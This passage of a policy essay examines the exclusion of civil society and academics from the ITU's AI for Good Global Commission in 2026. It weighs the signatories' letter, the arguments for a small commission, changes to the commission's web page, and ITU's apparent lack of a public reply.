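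Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who specialises in children's safety, signed the letter and made a narrower argument to Stokel-Walker. She was sure governments were doing their best, but thought groups working on the ground were "quickest to hear the voices of those who are affected". This seems right for many harms. A women's organisation in Kampala, for example, is likely to hear from victims of fake sexual images long before a ministry has statistics on them. Early reports don't guarantee a good remedy, but the commission's members need to know about a problem before they can consider how to address it.

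Giulio Coppi, senior humanitarian officer at the digital rights organisation Access Now, said more bluntly that the Global Dialogue had "sounded the alarm bells" about AI's humanitarian risks, while the AI for Good Global Summit had spent the week "listening to what the industry say 'good' means". Access Now is not among the signatories, and it planned its own "Not AI for Good" summit for the following week. Coppi was criticising the summit rather than the commission's membership, but the commission meets at the summit and companies hold most of its seats, so his criticism can reasonably be applied to the commission too.

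Nobody elected the signatories. Nigerians can vote out their government but have no say over who runs Paradigm Initiative, and many rights groups depend on foreign donors. This objection would be strong if the signatories claimed to speak for the public, but they claim only that civil society and academics have often served as a "bridge" between policymakers and the people technology affects. The objection is also weaker in countries where elections are not free, and it does not justify the 27 seats that companies hold.

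I think the best argument for a civil society seat is that whoever held it would be more likely to ask whether a problem needs AI at all. The commission's companies sell or use AI, and its governments want more of it, so hardly any members have a reason to ask. People at the 8 July event did raise the question, and suggested that the answer may sometimes be better training or a change in how an institution works. Aneja and Gupta similarly object to the UN's habit of treating more access to AI as desirable in itself, without asking who profits from its spread.

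In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions wrote that the 2.2 billion people who are offline are also largely missing from the data developers use to build AI systems. The coalitions doubted that connectivity alone would fix this, and proposed treating data about these people, collected with their consent, as basic infrastructure alongside networks. The commission could use this idea in its work on access, because a phone connection in rural Namibia is less useful if the health assistant it reaches was trained on almost no data about the people who live there.

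### How far civil society was excluded

Livingstone told Stokel-Walker that civil society was present in Geneva but excluded from the commission. The letter makes a weaker claim, referring in one place to the "limited presence" of civil society. Two commissioners come from foundations or similar bodies, the B Team and the Human Technology Foundation. They could be counted either way, since neither body is a rights group like those that organised the letter. No commissioner holds a seat as an academic, whereas the UN chose people from both academia and civil society for the Scientific Panel.

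Outside the commission, civil society had a good deal of access that week. ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026) reports over 12,000 participants at the summit and the WSIS Forum, including civil society. More than 1,000 organisations from outside government took part in the Global Dialogue, according to CADE, though that figure includes companies and international bodies. Civil society also sent the largest share of written submissions beforehand, as Aneja and Gupta note, and more than half of all written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

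The signatories included the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network with members and associates in more than 60 countries. APC also gave a keynote to the Dialogue's high-level segment on 7 July. In the speech, Raman Jit Singh Chima told the ministers and diplomats that he felt "a bit uneasy" (APC, 2026). He said governments were still working to get the rules for the internet right and were now under great pressure to leap ahead to AI.

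Some of the groups that attended told the 8 July event that they had had no chance to engage, and described certain consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". The five coalitions said they had few opportunities to deal directly with governments and that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented. They asked for help with visas, especially for people from the Global South. Egriselda López, one of the Dialogue's co-chairs, told participants that their involvement "is not an accessory, it is essential", and conceded that voices were missing, partly because of language barriers.

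López had no authority over the commission, which the signatories of the letter were still asking to include them. The Dialogue's organisers, by contrast, let civil society take part, heard complaints about how they had done it, and can change the format for the second session.

### The case for a small group of decision-makers

Supporters of the commission see its narrow membership as its main advantage. Axios described the aim as connecting the executives who build advanced AI with political leaders as countries' rules for it diverge. In its overview of the commission, ITU said the purpose was "not simply to advance dialogue" but to find practical ways forward. Unlike a professor or a campaigner, a chief executive can offer training or cloud computing immediately.

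Experience with larger forums partly supports this. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), written about the Dialogue, observes that the inclusiveness that makes a universal forum legitimate also makes it harder for everyone to agree on anything substantive. On this view, the UN can have both a Dialogue open to all and a commission limited to people who can act. Stokel-Walker adds that the commission can make it harder for companies and states to act alone.

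The argument is stronger for a small commission than for this one. With 44 members, it is already large for a working meeting, and ITU has said that more are coming, so three or four people from civil society would hardly change its size. They couldn't obstruct it either, since it makes no binding decisions. Executives might speak less freely in front of their critics, but Google and Microsoft have long experience of this. They helped found the Global Network Initiative, which brings companies together with rights groups and academics and which also signed the letter.

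A commissioner from civil society could also check what the executives deliver, which the executives can't credibly do themselves. If Amazon promised computing time to universities in Togo, someone with no stake in the answer could report a year later whether it had arrived.

The signatories would also take a risk by accepting seats. Three seats on a commission of 47 would be about 6 percent, enough for ITU to call the body inclusive but perhaps not enough to change a call to action. A group like KICTANet might better spend the time it would give the commission on Kenya's own AI rules.

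### The web page and ITU's response

On 30 June, before the AI for Good Global Commission first met, its *About the Commission* page said it brought together leaders from "government, business, civil society, and international institutions". By 19 August, the page no longer included civil society in the list, which read "government, business, and international institutions". Both versions call the members "a high-level multistakeholder group".

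The August copy also adds a promise of new commissioners, which was already on the AI for Good Global Commission home page on 11 August. The promise could cover civil society but doesn't mention it.

These are the dates when an archive saved the pages, not when ITU edited them, so ITU may have removed the words "civil society" before or after the letter appeared. It does not seem to have given a reason. The new list is closer to the actual membership than the old one.

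As of early December 2026, ITU does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter, and there is no visible report of the meeting the signatories requested in Geneva or of a civil society appointment. A private reply or conversation is quite possible. According to ITU, Bogdan-Martin said on 8 July that the week in Geneva was about connecting policy discussions to "consultations with civil society", but she was describing the week's events in general rather than answering the signatories.

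Because Bogdan-Martin was re-elected, the signatories can put the same requests to her again. They can do so in person at the second Global Dialogue in New York on 3–4 May 2027.
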